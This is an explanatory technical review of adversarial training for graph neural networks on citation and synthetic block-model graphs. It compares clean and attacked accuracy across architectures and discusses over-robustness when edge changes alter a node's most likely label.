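$$\hat{Y}=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^k H\Big),\qquad H=f_\theta(X)$$

H holds the scores that a small ordinary network f computes from the features X. Each multiplication by the normalised adjacency matrix Â spreads the scores one step along the graph's links, and γₖ is the learned weight on the scores after k steps. The weights can be negative, which helps on graphs whose links mostly join nodes of different classes.

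The three-node graph shows how these weights affect robustness. After the attack, node 1's own feature is 1 and its one-step score is −0.48. A model that uses only the one-step score misclassifies the node, while one that weights the feature and the score equally gets 0.26 and classifies it correctly. The attacker cannot change the γ₀ term, so raising γ₀ is an easy way to make the model robust.

Robustness gained this way can lower clean accuracy. Suppose node 1's own feature were −0.2, which points to the wrong class. On the unaltered graph, its one-step score would be 0.40, and weighting the two equally would give 0.10, which is still correct. A model that uses only γ₀ would give −0.2 and misclassify the node even without an attack.

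ChebNetII, the fifth architecture, learns a similar sum but uses Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family for approximating functions. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Chebyshev Approximation, Revisited*, He, Wei and Wen (2022) attribute the weak results of an earlier Chebyshev model to overfitting, because nothing kept the weights of the high-order terms small. ChebNetII learns the filter's values at a few fixed points and computes the weights from them. Its filters can be rewritten in powers of the adjacency matrix, so it can represent almost the same filters as GPRGNN. In these experiments it omits the self-links and uses much heavier dropout, the random removal of inputs during training.

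### What the models learned to ignore

A GPRGNN has only eleven weights, so researchers can see how adversarial training changes it. Gosch and colleagues examined these weights on Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed.

Ordinary training on the citation networks produces a low-pass filter, which makes the scores of linked papers more alike. Training against PR-BCD instead produces a high-pass filter, which emphasises how a paper differs from its neighbours. Only the weights γ₀, γ₂ and to a lesser extent γ₄ remain large, while those for odd numbers of steps fall close to zero. Gosch and colleagues explain that two steps can lead from a node to a neighbour and back, so the even terms mostly return a node's own information. The pattern resembles the one Chien and colleagues found on synthetic graphs whose links carry no information. On Karate Club, a small social network, the resulting model almost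 ignored the edges.

Training against LR-BCD makes the model more robust while keeping it low-pass, which is the best argument for local constraints. If an attacker can rewire whole neighbourhoods during training, the links become useless and a flexible model learns to ignore them. Local constraints preserve most of each neighbourhood, so the links remain useful.

The claim about ignoring edges is probably too strong for the citation networks. In tests by Chien and colleagues, with labels for 2.5% of the nodes, a plain network that ignores edges reached 50.3% accuracy on Cora, while GPRGNN reached 79.5%. The GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD has 79.9% clean accuracy on unseen Cora papers, which would be surprising if it ignored citations. Pseudo-labels may explain part of this accuracy, since they let the model learn how words relate to classes from far more than 140 papers. The published comparisons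 do not include a plain network trained on the same pseudo-labels, which would have shown how much the edges still contribute.

### Results on three citation networks

The headline comparison is between an adversarially trained GPRGNN and an ordinary GCN, which differ in architecture, self-training and adversarial training. On Citeseer, under a 25% LR-BCD attack, the GPRGNN scores 70.1% and the GCN 45.3%. Of the 24.8-point difference, switching from an ordinary GCN to an ordinary GPRGNN accounts for 5.5 points, adding self-training for another 12.9, and adding adversarial training for the last 6.4.

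The same applies to the comparison with Soft Median, an earlier defence that replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median. Soft Median scores 61.5% under this attack, while GPRGNN already scores 63.7% with self-training alone.

The table shows three stages for each architecture. "Both" means self-training plus adversarial training against LR-BCD with a 20% budget. The attack is LR-BCD with a 25% budget.

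| Dataset and architecture | Clean, ordinary | Clean, self-trained | Clean, both | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, self-trained | Attacked, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GCN | 72.0% | 73.1% | 71.8% | 45.3% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Citeseer, GAT | 68.4% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 29.4% | 38.6% | 53.7% |
| Citeseer, APPNP | 72.2% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 48.3% | 54.0% | 56.4% |
| Citeseer, GPRGNN | 74.2% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
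| Citeseer, ChebNetII | 73.1% | 72.2% | 75.7% | 55.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| Cora, GCN | 79.9% | 80.5% | 80.4% | 47.9% | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| Cora, GAT | 77.2% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 54.4% |
| Cora, APPNP | 81.5% | 81.9% | 81.7% | 55.1% | 61.3% | 62.6% |
| Cora, GPRGNN | 81.9% | 82.7% | 82.5% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Cora, ChebNetII | 80.9% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 56.1% | 59.6% | 57.9% |
| Cora-ML, GCN | 82.5% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 59.4% |
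| Cora-ML, GAT | 80.7% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 27.1% | 31.5% | 59.2% |
| Cora-ML, APPNP | 83.1% | 83.9% | 83.4% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| Cora-ML, GPRGNN | 83.4% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 57.1% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
| Cora-ML, ChebNetII | 82.3% | 84.3% | 83.4% | 55.5% | 59.3% | 63.5% |

GPRGNN has the highest accuracy under attack on all three datasets. On Citeseer, adversarial training raises its robust accuracy by 6.4 points over self-training and leaves its clean accuracy unchanged, while GCN gains only 1.7 points and loses 1.3 points of clean accuracy. GCN and APPNP, the two architectures that combine neighbours with fixed weights, gain between 1.0 and 3.6 points across the three datasets. They can learn little from the altered graphs because they cannot change those weights.

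ChebNetII fits this explanation less well. It can learn nearly the same filters as GPRGNN, yet its accuracy under attack is 8 to 12 points lower. The heavier dropout might be responsible, but no experiment isolates it. On Cora, ChebNetII's clean accuracy fell by 9.0 points, with a standard error of 9.6 points, which suggests that training failed on one of the three splits. Training the same architecture against PR-BCD lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points.

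Adversarial training also helps less against small attacks. Under an LR-BCD attack with a 10% budget, it raises the self-trained GPRGNN's accuracy by 2.5 points on Citeseer and 4.1 on Cora-ML, but lowers it by 0.2 on Cora. With a 5% budget, the gains are 0.8 points on Citeseer, 1.3 on Cora-ML and 0.0 on Cora. A defender who expects only small attacks on a citation network could get most of the benefit from self-training, which is simpler and takes much less compute.

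### When training has no local limits

The next table gives the change in percentage points when training against PR-BCD replaces self-training alone. The attack is PR-BCD with a 25% budget.

| Architecture | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Cora-ML, clean | Cora-ML, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | −1.1 | −1.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| GAT | +0.9 | +11.8 | +2.1 | +16.9 | +1.5 | +15.0 |
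| APPNP | +0.3 | +0.6 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| GPRGNN | −1.1 | +6.7 | −2.8 | +5.5 | −2.1 | +14.1 |
| ChebNetII | +3.2 | +9.4 | −0.8 | +3.0 | −0.7 | +5.0 |

For GCN and APPNP, adversarial training against PR-BCD adds almost no benefit beyond that of self-training. On Citeseer, it even makes the GCN less accurate under PR-BCD, the attack used in training.

Training against PR-BCD makes GPRGNN much more robust but lowers its clean accuracy on all of these datasets, most of all on Cora, where it falls from 82.7% to 79.9%. Gosch and colleagues compare this model with an ordinary GCN, which also has 79.9%, so the loss does not appear in their headline figures. Training against LR-BCD lowers GPRGNN's clean accuracy by 0.2 points on Cora and 1.3 on Cora-ML. The difference is consistent with the learned weights, which show that the PR-BCD model relies less on citations, and citations are useful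 on an unaltered graph.

### How much three splits can show

Each Cora test set is 10 per cent of the dataset, or about 250 papers, so a loss of 2.8 points is roughly seven papers per split. The standard errors for the two models are 1.0 and 0.6 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, and the loss is about 2.4 standard errors. That would be fairly persuasive with many splits but is less so with three.

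The gains in robustness vary even more. GPRGNN gains 6.4 points on Citeseer, with a standard error of about 5.9 calculated in the same way, and 8.9 points on Cora-ML, with a standard error of 3.7. The models share the same splits, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but the paper does not report one. The margins are themselves rough, since one certified accuracy of 38.3% appears with a margin of 11.5 points in one place and 7.2 in another.

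In the main Citeseer results, GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD has 73.7% clean accuracy and 70.1% accuracy under the 25% attack. A further set of results in the appendix gives 72.9% and 64.6%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which is almost as large as the gain from adversarial training on that dataset.

Under 25% attacks, adversarial training raises GPRGNN's robust accuracy above self-training alone on Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed, with both types of attack. This consistency is better evidence than any single figure. Clean accuracy does not change consistently across architectures. Over the 19 combinations of architecture and dataset, including four on Pubmed, the median change from self-training alone is −0.1 points for training against LR-BCD and −0.2 for PR-BCD. The typical loss beyond self-training is therefore too small to measure on these four graphs. GPRGNN trained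 without local limits is the most likely exception.

### Whether GAT became more robust than GCN

In their discussion of earlier work, Gosch and colleagues write that an adversarially trained GAT is no more robust than a GCN, but their Citeseer results do not obviously support this. After training against a 25% PR-BCD attack, GAT has 59.8% accuracy under that attack and GCN has 43.8%. Even GPRGNN is less than five percentage points ahead of GAT.

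The remark holds up better under LR-BCD, where GAT has 53.7% and GCN 56.2%. There is also good reason to distrust the PR-BCD figure. The two attacks have the same overall budget, but only LR-BCD has local limits, so PR-BCD can make any set of changes that LR-BCD can. The strongest possible PR-BCD attack must therefore do at least as much damage. Yet the GAT trained against PR-BCD scores 55.6% under LR-BCD, 4.2 points lower than under PR-BCD. This means PR-BCD failed to find the worst case without local limits, which is at most 55.6%.

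The same reversal appears for the ordinary GAT on Citeseer, with 29.4% under LR-BCD and 35.7% under PR-BCD, and again on Cora and Cora-ML. So GAT appears robust to PR-BCD partly because PR-BCD attacks it poorly. One possible cause is that attention's response to fractional edges poorly predicts its response to whole ones. LR-BCD keeps its largest changes intact, while PR-BCD trims every change by the same amount and may spread its budget more thinly.

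Adversarial training still helps GAT. Under LR-BCD it adds 15.1 points beyond self-training on Citeseer, 15.3 on Cora and 27.7 on Cora-ML, the largest gains of any architecture, and clean accuracy rises slightly each time. But GAT starts so far behind that these gains only bring it to about the level of a GCN. This is consistent with the remark that GAT cannot exceed that level.

### Results beyond the small citation networks

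For Pubmed, Squirrel and WikiCS, the main comparison is between an ordinary GPRGNN and an adversarially trained one. Squirrel consists of web pages whose links often join pages of different classes. WikiCS comes from Wikipedia and has more varied neighbourhoods than the citation networks. The training budget is again 20%, and training and testing use the same type of attack.

| Dataset and attack | Clean, ordinary → adversarial | 25% attack, ordinary → adversarial |
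|---|---|---|
| Pubmed, LR-BCD | 78.8% → 80.5% | 54.0% → 74.7% |
| Pubmed, PR-BCD | 78.8% → 80.4% | 42.7% → 68.8% |
| Squirrel, LR-BCD | 40.0% → 37.8% | 28.4% → 33.8% |
| Squirrel, PR-BCD | 40.4% → 38.4% | 15.3% → 28.9% |
| WikiCS, LR-BCD | 72.8% → 73.3% | 49.7% → 62.8% |
| WikiCS, PR-BCD | 72.8% → 73.2% | 50.0% → 54.1% |

The method performs best on Pubmed, where adversarial training against LR-BCD adds 12.9 points of robust accuracy and 1.4 points of clean accuracy over self-training alone. No separate self-training figures exist for Squirrel and WikiCS.

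On Squirrel, adversarial training with either attack lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Each loss is between one and two standard errors, so neither is conclusive. An ordinary GCN has 42.0% clean accuracy there, about four points more than the robust GPRGNN. On WikiCS, adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy, but the robust GPRGNN is still one to two points less accurate than an ordinary GCN on the unaltered graph. The choice of architecture can therefore lower clean accuracy, which a comparison within one architecture does not show.

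The effect of adversarial training alone is clearest on OGB arXiv, the same citation network as ogbn-arxiv in the FLAG experiments, because all its training papers have labels and self-training was not used. The network has 169,343 papers, so an attack that considers every pair would need terabytes of memory. Training against LR-BCD used less than 20 GB and took about ten seconds per epoch. The training budget was 5%, and LR-BCD limited the changes at each node to a quarter of its edges.

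| Model on OGB arXiv | Clean | LR-BCD, 5% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP, ordinary | 70.6% | 52.4% | 48.4% | 46.9% |
| APPNP, trained against LR-BCD | 68.2% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| APPNP, trained against PR-BCD | 68.2% | 55.4% | 52.6% | 44.7% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 71.9% | 54.6% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| GPRGNN, trained against LR-BCD | 70.9% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 48.4% |
| GPRGNN, trained against PR-BCD | 70.3% | 55.5% | 52.7% | 44.4% |

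Every adversarially trained model lost 1.0 to 2.4 points of clean accuracy. The standard errors of the clean accuracies are at most 0.4 points, so the losses are real.

When trained against LR-BCD, APPNP gained 5.6 points of accuracy under the 10% LR-BCD attack, which was reasonable given its loss of clean accuracy. GPRGNN gained only 1.2 points under the same attack, and training against PR-BCD lowered its accuracy under the 10% PR-BCD attack by 5.9 points. This reverses the pattern on the small graphs, where GPRGNN benefited far more than APPNP. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the structure of this large graph makes even small percentage budgets very damaging. They also report that a GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD at a 10% budget withstood twice as many edge changes before it became less accurate than a network that ignores edges. That measure is more favourable than accuracy at a fixed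 budget, and the training budget differs from the one in the table.

The arXiv results don't show how clean accuracy would change on other graphs with plentiful labels. They do suggest that scarce labels and pseudo-labels partly explain why robustness improved on Cora and Citeseer without a loss of clean accuracy.

### An argument that the cost is built in

Lee and Park (2025) take the opposite view in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*. They argue that adversarial training must trade clean accuracy against robustness because it asks one model to do two jobs. They split the nodes into those within reach of an altered edge and those out of reach. With λ for the share out of reach, the training loss becomes

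$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out of reach}}\big[\ell(f(G,v),y_v)\big]+(1-\lambda)\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\mathbb{E}_{\text{in reach}}\big[\ell(f(\tilde G,v),y_v)\big]$$

A larger budget lets the attack reach more nodes, so λ falls and the model learns less from unaltered neighbourhoods. Heavy changes may also remove all the information a neighbourhood carries about the label. Lee and Park propose training an ordinary classifier on the clean graph and a separate model to repair altered graphs before classification.

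The two aims share one loss in the formula, but they need not conflict, since a model could do well on both terms. The formula's prediction for GPRGNN, which uses nodes up to ten steps away, is also doubtful. In a small citation network, nearly every paper is within ten steps of an altered edge, so λ is close to zero and clean accuracy should fall sharply. Yet it barely changed on Citeseer and Cora under LR-BCD training. How much of a node's neighbourhood stays intact evidently matters more than whether the node is within reach of a change. The explanation does fit GPRGNN's drops in clean accuracy under PR-BCD training, when whole neighbourhoods may change.

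### How far to trust the robust accuracies

PR-BCD and LR-BCD both follow gradients, and a better search can find more damaging changes. *EvA*, by Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), describes an evolutionary attack that needs no gradients and directly tries to lower accuracy. It starts with many random lists of edge changes, keeps the lists that lower accuracy most, combines parts of them and adds random variation. In the same inductive setting, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack.

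Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that a gradient measures the effect of a small change to one edge, while flipping two whole edges together can have the opposite effect. Larger blocks or more steps did not noticeably improve PR-BCD. The robust accuracies from 2023 are therefore upper estimates, and the gaps between models could shrink or grow under a stronger attack.

Certificates measure robustness without relying on any particular attack. Gosch and colleagues classify each node by majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph, then use a statistical test to find which votes no attacker could overturn within a given number of edge changes. On Citeseer, adversarial training raises the share of nodes that are both correctly classified and certified against three added edges from 1.7% to 12.4% for a GCN. For a GPRGNN, training against LR-BCD raises it from 44.1% to 69.1%.

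The certificates apply to the majority vote, not to a single run of the model. The random copies are very noisy. Each loses 60% of its edges and gains 1% of all possible new ones, which gives every paper twenty or more false links. An ordinary GCN classifies only 38.3% of the nodes correctly under these conditions, even without an attack. Still, the certificates confirm that GPRGNN's advantage over GCN is not only due to PR-BCD or LR-BCD failing to find the right edges. They cannot show how much adversarial training contributes, because the certified results include no model with self-training alone.

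## When an edge change alters the correct label: tests on synthetic graphs

Every robust accuracy cited so far rests on the assumption that an edge change leaves a node's correct label unchanged. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on synthetic graphs, where they could calculate each node's most likely label. They found that common budgets for edge changes often allow changes that make a different label more likely. A model that keeps its original prediction after such changes fails to use relevant information in the edges, which may explain part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

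### A random graph with a known best classifier

The contextual stochastic block model (CSBM) generates a graph one node at a time. It assigns each new node to one of two classes with equal probability, then draws the node's features from a normal distribution centred on the class's average. It links the new node to each existing node with probability p if the two share a class and q if they do not.

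Gosch and colleagues set p to 0.63% and q to 0.15%. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a node then has about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, almost exactly as in Cora. They also varied K, the distance between the average features of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. When K is small, the features are weak evidence of a node's class and the edges matter a lot.

Anyone who knows how the graph was generated can calculate the probability of each class from a node's features and edges. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no other method can be right more often on average. At K = 1.5, it is right 76.5% of the time using features alone and 93.1% of the time using edges as well. At K = 5, adding the edges raises its accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

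The Bayes classifier provides the reference for the correct label. If its prediction changes after an attack, the most likely label has changed, so a GNN whose prediction also changes has not made a mistake. The tests were inductive. For each value of K, the researchers generated ten fully labelled training graphs and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time.

### Three changes that alter the label

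Call the classes A and B, and suppose they are equally large. For a node with features x, a neighbours in class A and b neighbours in class B, the log-odds of class A are

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{2\,\mu^{\top}x}{\sigma^2}+1.44\,(a-b)$$

where μ and −μ are the class averages and σ is the standard deviation of each feature. A positive total favours A. The number 1.44 comes from the edge probabilities. A link to a class A node is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if the new node is in class A, and the natural logarithm of 4.2 is about 1.44. (The absence of a link is also very weak evidence, which affects only the third decimal place.)

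The features of a class A node contribute K²/2 on average, or about 1.13 at K = 1.5. A node with typical features and two class A neighbours therefore starts at 1.13 + 2 × 1.44, or about 4.0. Suppose an attacker deletes both links and adds a link to a class B node.

| Attacker's changes | Log-odds of A | Probability of A | A model that still answers A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 98% | correct |
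| Delete one link | 2.6 | 93% | correctly robust |
| Delete both links | 1.1 | 75% | correctly robust |
| Delete both, add one to class B | −0.3 | 42% | over-robust |

After the third change, B is narrowly the better answer. Adding three links to class B nodes and deleting none would give the same total. Gosch and colleagues prove that in any CSBM where links favour the same class, deleting a same-class link has the same effect as adding an opposite-class link, and no other single change does more to shift the correct label.

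The "correct" label here is the most likely one assuming nobody has tampered with the graph, and this definition suits some attacks better than others. If an attacker takes over an honest user's account and links it to fraudsters, the account's class has changed, and a model that keeps the old label is wrong. But a fraudster who links to honest users to look respectable is still a fraudster. In that case, the defender would want the model to keep the fraud label even after the links suggest an honest user, whereas the Bayes classifier would mislabel the account.

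### Adversarial and over-robust examples

Gosch and colleagues use a reference classifier g to define two kinds of failure for a classifier f. Both definitions require f and g to agree on the original graph, because a disagreement there is an ordinary error.

An altered graph is an adversarial example for f at a node if the alteration changes f's output but not g's, and an over-robust example if it changes g's output but not f's. In the table above, a model that switched to B after the first deletion would have misclassified an adversarial example. A model that still predicted A after the third change would be over-robust.

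The usual robustness tests only look for the first failure. They also give a model credit for the second, because they compare every prediction with the original label. To measure how much of a model's robustness is of this unwanted kind, the researchers count the changes it withstands at each node, divide by the node's number of neighbours and average over the test nodes. They call this R(f). They then repeat the count but stop where g changes its answer, which gives R(f, g). Over-robustness is the share of the first figure that disappears:

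$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

If a model keeps predicting A through four edge changes at the example node, only the first two count towards R(f, g), so half of its measured robustness there is over-robustness.

### How often common budgets change the label

Gosch and colleagues next linked each test node to as many opposite-class nodes as the budget allowed and checked whether the Bayes classifier's prediction changed. The largest budget, the node's degree plus two, is similar to the one Zügner and colleagues used in the first attacks on GNNs. The table shows the share of test nodes whose most likely label changed.

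| Changes allowed at the node | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 19.8% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 38.2% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 73.0% | 66.6% | 58.1% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 49.1% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree + 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 92.9% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

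When the correct label depends on the graph's edges, two edge changes are enough to alter it for a fair number of nodes, and a budget of a node's degree plus two is enough for nearly all of them. This is because most nodes have so few neighbours that a handful of edges determines their class. A global budget with no limit per node allows even more changes around a single node.

These figures count the nodes for which some permitted attack changes the label, not the share of permitted attacks that change it. Random edge changes would alter the label less often, because many would link a node to its own class. But adversarial training searches for harmful changes, and links to the opposite class are both the most harmful and the most likely to change the label.

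### How over-robust ordinary GNNs are

The researchers tested six GNNs, including SGC (a GCN without the nonlinear function) and GATv2 (a revised GAT). The table gives their over-robustness at K = 1.5, with an attack budget equal to the target node's degree. The weak attack links the target to opposite-class nodes with similar features. Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, uses a simplified GCN to select changes, which are then applied to the GNN being tested. GR-BCD, a greedy attack related to PR-BCD, is adaptive, and the researchers could run it on only four of the GNNs.

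| Model | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 19.8% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| SGC | 20.1% | 1.4% | – |
| APPNP | 19.6% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| GAT | 21.2% | 11.0% | 3.7% |
| GATv2 | 21.2% | 13.8% | 4.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 22.2% | 12.3% | – |
| Plain network that ignores edges | 25.5% | 25.0% | – |

Against the weak attack, about a fifth of every GNN's measured robustness is over-robustness. The share rises as the features become less informative and is 29% to 32% at K = 0.5. It is much smaller under GR-BCD, because a strong attack usually flips the prediction before the correct label changes. Gosch and colleagues conclude that robustness measured with a strong adaptive attack is a good substitute for robustness that accounts for label changes. Weak attacks can be misleading. Under one that adds random links to nodes of the opposite class, label propagation looked by far the least robust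 method, but at K = 0.5 and below it was the most robust once graphs whose correct label had changed were excluded.

That reassurance may not extend to adversarially trained models, since the paper tested no defended GNNs. The plain network never changes its answer when edges change, so it shows what perfect resistance within this budget would look like. Even under Nettack, a quarter of its robustness is over-robustness. A GNN that learned to withstand every attack within the budget would have the same proportion of over-robustness. The paper's conclusion leaves open what kind of robustness defences improve.

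### Adding label propagation

Label propagation spreads known labels along edges and ignores features. Each round mixes a node's own starting label with the current scores of its neighbours:

$$F^{(t)}=\alpha\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}F^{(t-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,Y$$

Row i of Y holds the known label of node i, D holds the neighbour counts, and α sets how much weight the neighbours get. To combine the method with a GNN, Gosch and colleagues filled the rows of Y for unlabelled nodes with the GNN's predicted probabilities, then ran the propagation.

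| Model, alone → with label propagation | Clean accuracy, K = 0.5 | Clean accuracy, K = 1.5 | Clean accuracy, K = 5 | Over-robustness, weak attack, K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5% → 86.1% | 87.3% → 89.8% | 96.0% → 94.7% | 19.8% → 15.2% |
| SGC | 73.5% → 87.0% | 87.9% → 90.4% | 96.2% → 95.0% | 20.1% → 14.8% |
| APPNP | 76.7% → 86.3% | 87.7% → 89.6% | 95.5% → 95.0% | 19.6% → 14.8% |
| GAT | 77.6% → 86.7% | 85.2% → 89.7% | 95.5% → 94.7% | 21.2% → 14.4% |
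| GATv2 | 76.7% → 86.4% | 86.1% → 89.6% | 99.3% → 99.2% | 21.2% → 15.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 70.6% → 86.4% | 86.0% → 90.2% | 99.4% → 99.3% | 22.2% → 15.8% |
| Plain network | 57.2% → 88.8% | 74.3% → 91.3% | 99.0% → 99.3% | 25.5% → 14.4% |

Adding label propagation reduced over-robustness in every case. This is expected for the weak attack, which selects opposite-class nodes with misleading features. Such a neighbour barely changes the output of a GNN that averages features, but label propagation uses its label as evidence for the other class. Adversarial robustness also often rose when edges mattered. Under Nettack, the plain network with label propagation was the most robust combination for K up to 3.

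Adding label propagation to a GNN raises clean accuracy substantially at low K, where the features are poor, mostly because label propagation alone reaches 89.2% at every K. At K = 0.5, it is more accurate alone than combined with any of the GNNs. From K = 3 upwards, adding it slightly lowers the accuracy of most GNNs, by up to 1.3 points for GCN at K = 5, although the paper states that it does not lower test accuracy. These graphs suit label propagation unusually well because every training node has a label.

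### A theorem that accuracy and robustness need not conflict

Is it possible for one classifier to make as few ordinary errors as possible and also avoid both kinds of failure? Gosch and colleagues consider a classifier that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\big[\lambda_1\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}^{\text{over}}(f,g)\big]$$

The first term is the probability of misclassifying a newly added node. The others are the probabilities that an attacker within the budget can find an adversarial or an over-robust example for that node. The weights λ, λ₁ and λ₂ are non-negative.

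By the theorem, every classifier that minimises this sum is Bayes optimal, so requiring robustness never reduces accuracy. The reference g is the Bayes classifier, so a Bayes optimal f changes its prediction exactly when g does, and both robustness terms are zero. Its ordinary error is also the lowest possible. Any classifier that differs from it on more than a negligible set of graphs has a higher ordinary error, and the robustness terms can't offset this because they can't be negative.

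The result assumes that the training graph is fully labelled, the attack targets one new node, exact ties between classes practically never occur, and the set of models considered includes a Bayes optimal one. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2023), in *Optimality of Message-Passing Architectures for Sparse Graphs*, offer some support for the last assumption. They designed a GNN that, on very large, sparse CSBMs, can represent the best classifier among those that use only the features within a fixed distance. It behaves like a plain network, an ordinary graph convolution or something in between, depending on how informative the edges are. But the Bayes classifier in the theorem also uses the neighbours' known labels, which standard GNNs do not take as input. At K = 1.5, the trained GNNs reached at most 87.9% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the Bayes classifier.

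The theorem shows that a suitable classifier exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A second theorem shows that a classifier can have no adversarial or over-robust examples and still be inaccurate. A classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes classifier's answer has none, because both definitions apply only where the original prediction was correct.

Whether a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is unavoidable also depends largely on which edge changes count as attacks. The definition of robustness in these tests excludes changes that alter the most likely label, which rules out conflicts of the kind that Tsipras and colleagues constructed for images. The robust accuracy measured in earlier sections includes such changes, and the conflict returns under that measure. With K = 1.5 and a budget equal to each node's degree, an attacker can change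 the Bayes classifier's prediction from the original label at about half of the nodes, which reduces its robust accuracy to below 50%. A classifier that uses only the features has 76.5% accuracy with or without an attack. The Bayes classifier is therefore not the most robust one, although no other classifier can match its clean accuracy.

### How training on label-changed graphs can lower clean accuracy

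Adversarial training always keeps the original label. If the attack inside the training loop makes the three changes from the worked example, the model is trained to predict class A for the node, although B is now more likely. The easiest way for it to do this is to give edges less weight.

The CSBM lets us calculate how much clean accuracy this would lose. The results below are for a classifier that uses the features correctly but adds some weight w for each neighbour instead of 1.44. They use the recipe's probabilities at K = 1.5 and test robustness on the node from the worked example.

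| Weight per neighbour | Changes needed to flip the example node | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 (best possible) | 3 | 93.0% |
| 0.72 | 4 | 91.9% |
| 0.36 | 6 | 88.5% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 77.3% |

The loss in accuracy comes from nodes with misleading features. A class A node whose features contribute −2.0 and whose two neighbours are both in class A has a total of 0.9 with the best weight and −0.6 with half that weight, so the second classifier gets it wrong even without an attack. Halving the weight lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points, but each further gain in robustness lowers it by more.

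The claim that training on label-changing attacks would lower clean accuracy is inferred, not measured, although Gosch and colleagues also warn, in their later paper on adversarial training, that label-changing edits can be a problem for the method. The best evidence for the claim is the comparison in the previous section, where GPRGNN learned to rely less on citations and lost more clean accuracy when its training attack had no local constraint. Limiting the changes at each node to half its edges should preserve most labels. In the CSBM, a node with typical features always keeps its label under that limit if it has at least three same-class neighbours for every neighbour of the other class, and the average ratio is more than four to one.

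Gosch and colleagues also trained GPRGNN adversarially on another block-model graph, in which most links join different classes. With local constraints, clean accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.5%, while accuracy under the matching 25% attack rose from 59.6% to 67.0%. Without them, clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%, and accuracy under the matching attack rose from 55.6% to 60.9%. Both losses in clean accuracy are smaller than the standard errors, and the larger one came with local constraints, so this experiment does not support the explanation. They compared predictions only with the original labels, so the results cannot distinguish useful robustness from over-robustness.

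The accuracy losses on OGB arXiv are harder to explain this way, because they occurred even when training limited the changes at each node to a quarter of its edges. An average paper in that network has about nine neighbours in its own class and five among the other 39 classes, so the three changes this allows would seldom make another class more likely. Something other than wrong labels must have contributed to the losses, perhaps the difficulty of fitting both altered and unaltered graphs with one set of weights.

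### Whether real graphs behave the same way

No one knows the best possible classifier for a real graph, so over-robustness in real graphs remains a conjecture. Gosch and colleagues looked for signs of it in citation networks by linking papers to similar-looking papers from a single other class until a GCN's prediction changed. On Cora-ML, the median paper with one original link kept its predicted class after more than ten additions. With only 20 labelled papers per class, papers with one original link kept theirs after more than 40 additions on average on Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed, if the new neighbours all came from the class hardest to confuse with their own. A paper with one original link and 40 added links to another class probably no longer belongs to its original class.

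Adding label propagation reduced these numbers considerably and changed accuracy by about a point or less. On Cora, for example, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 87.8% with most papers labelled and from 82.3% to 83.0% with 20 labels per class. The synthetic results also held on a second type of random graph, in which a few nodes have very many links.

The same GCNs are too sensitive to other edge changes. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) searched for the smallest successful attack on each node of Cora and Citeseer. For many nodes, changing fewer edges than half the node's degree made a GCN misclassify it. A GCN's prediction can thus stay the same despite forty links to one class but change after one or two links to another. Adversarial training could in principle fix this fragility without making the insensitivity worse, but only if its attacks don't change the correct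 label.

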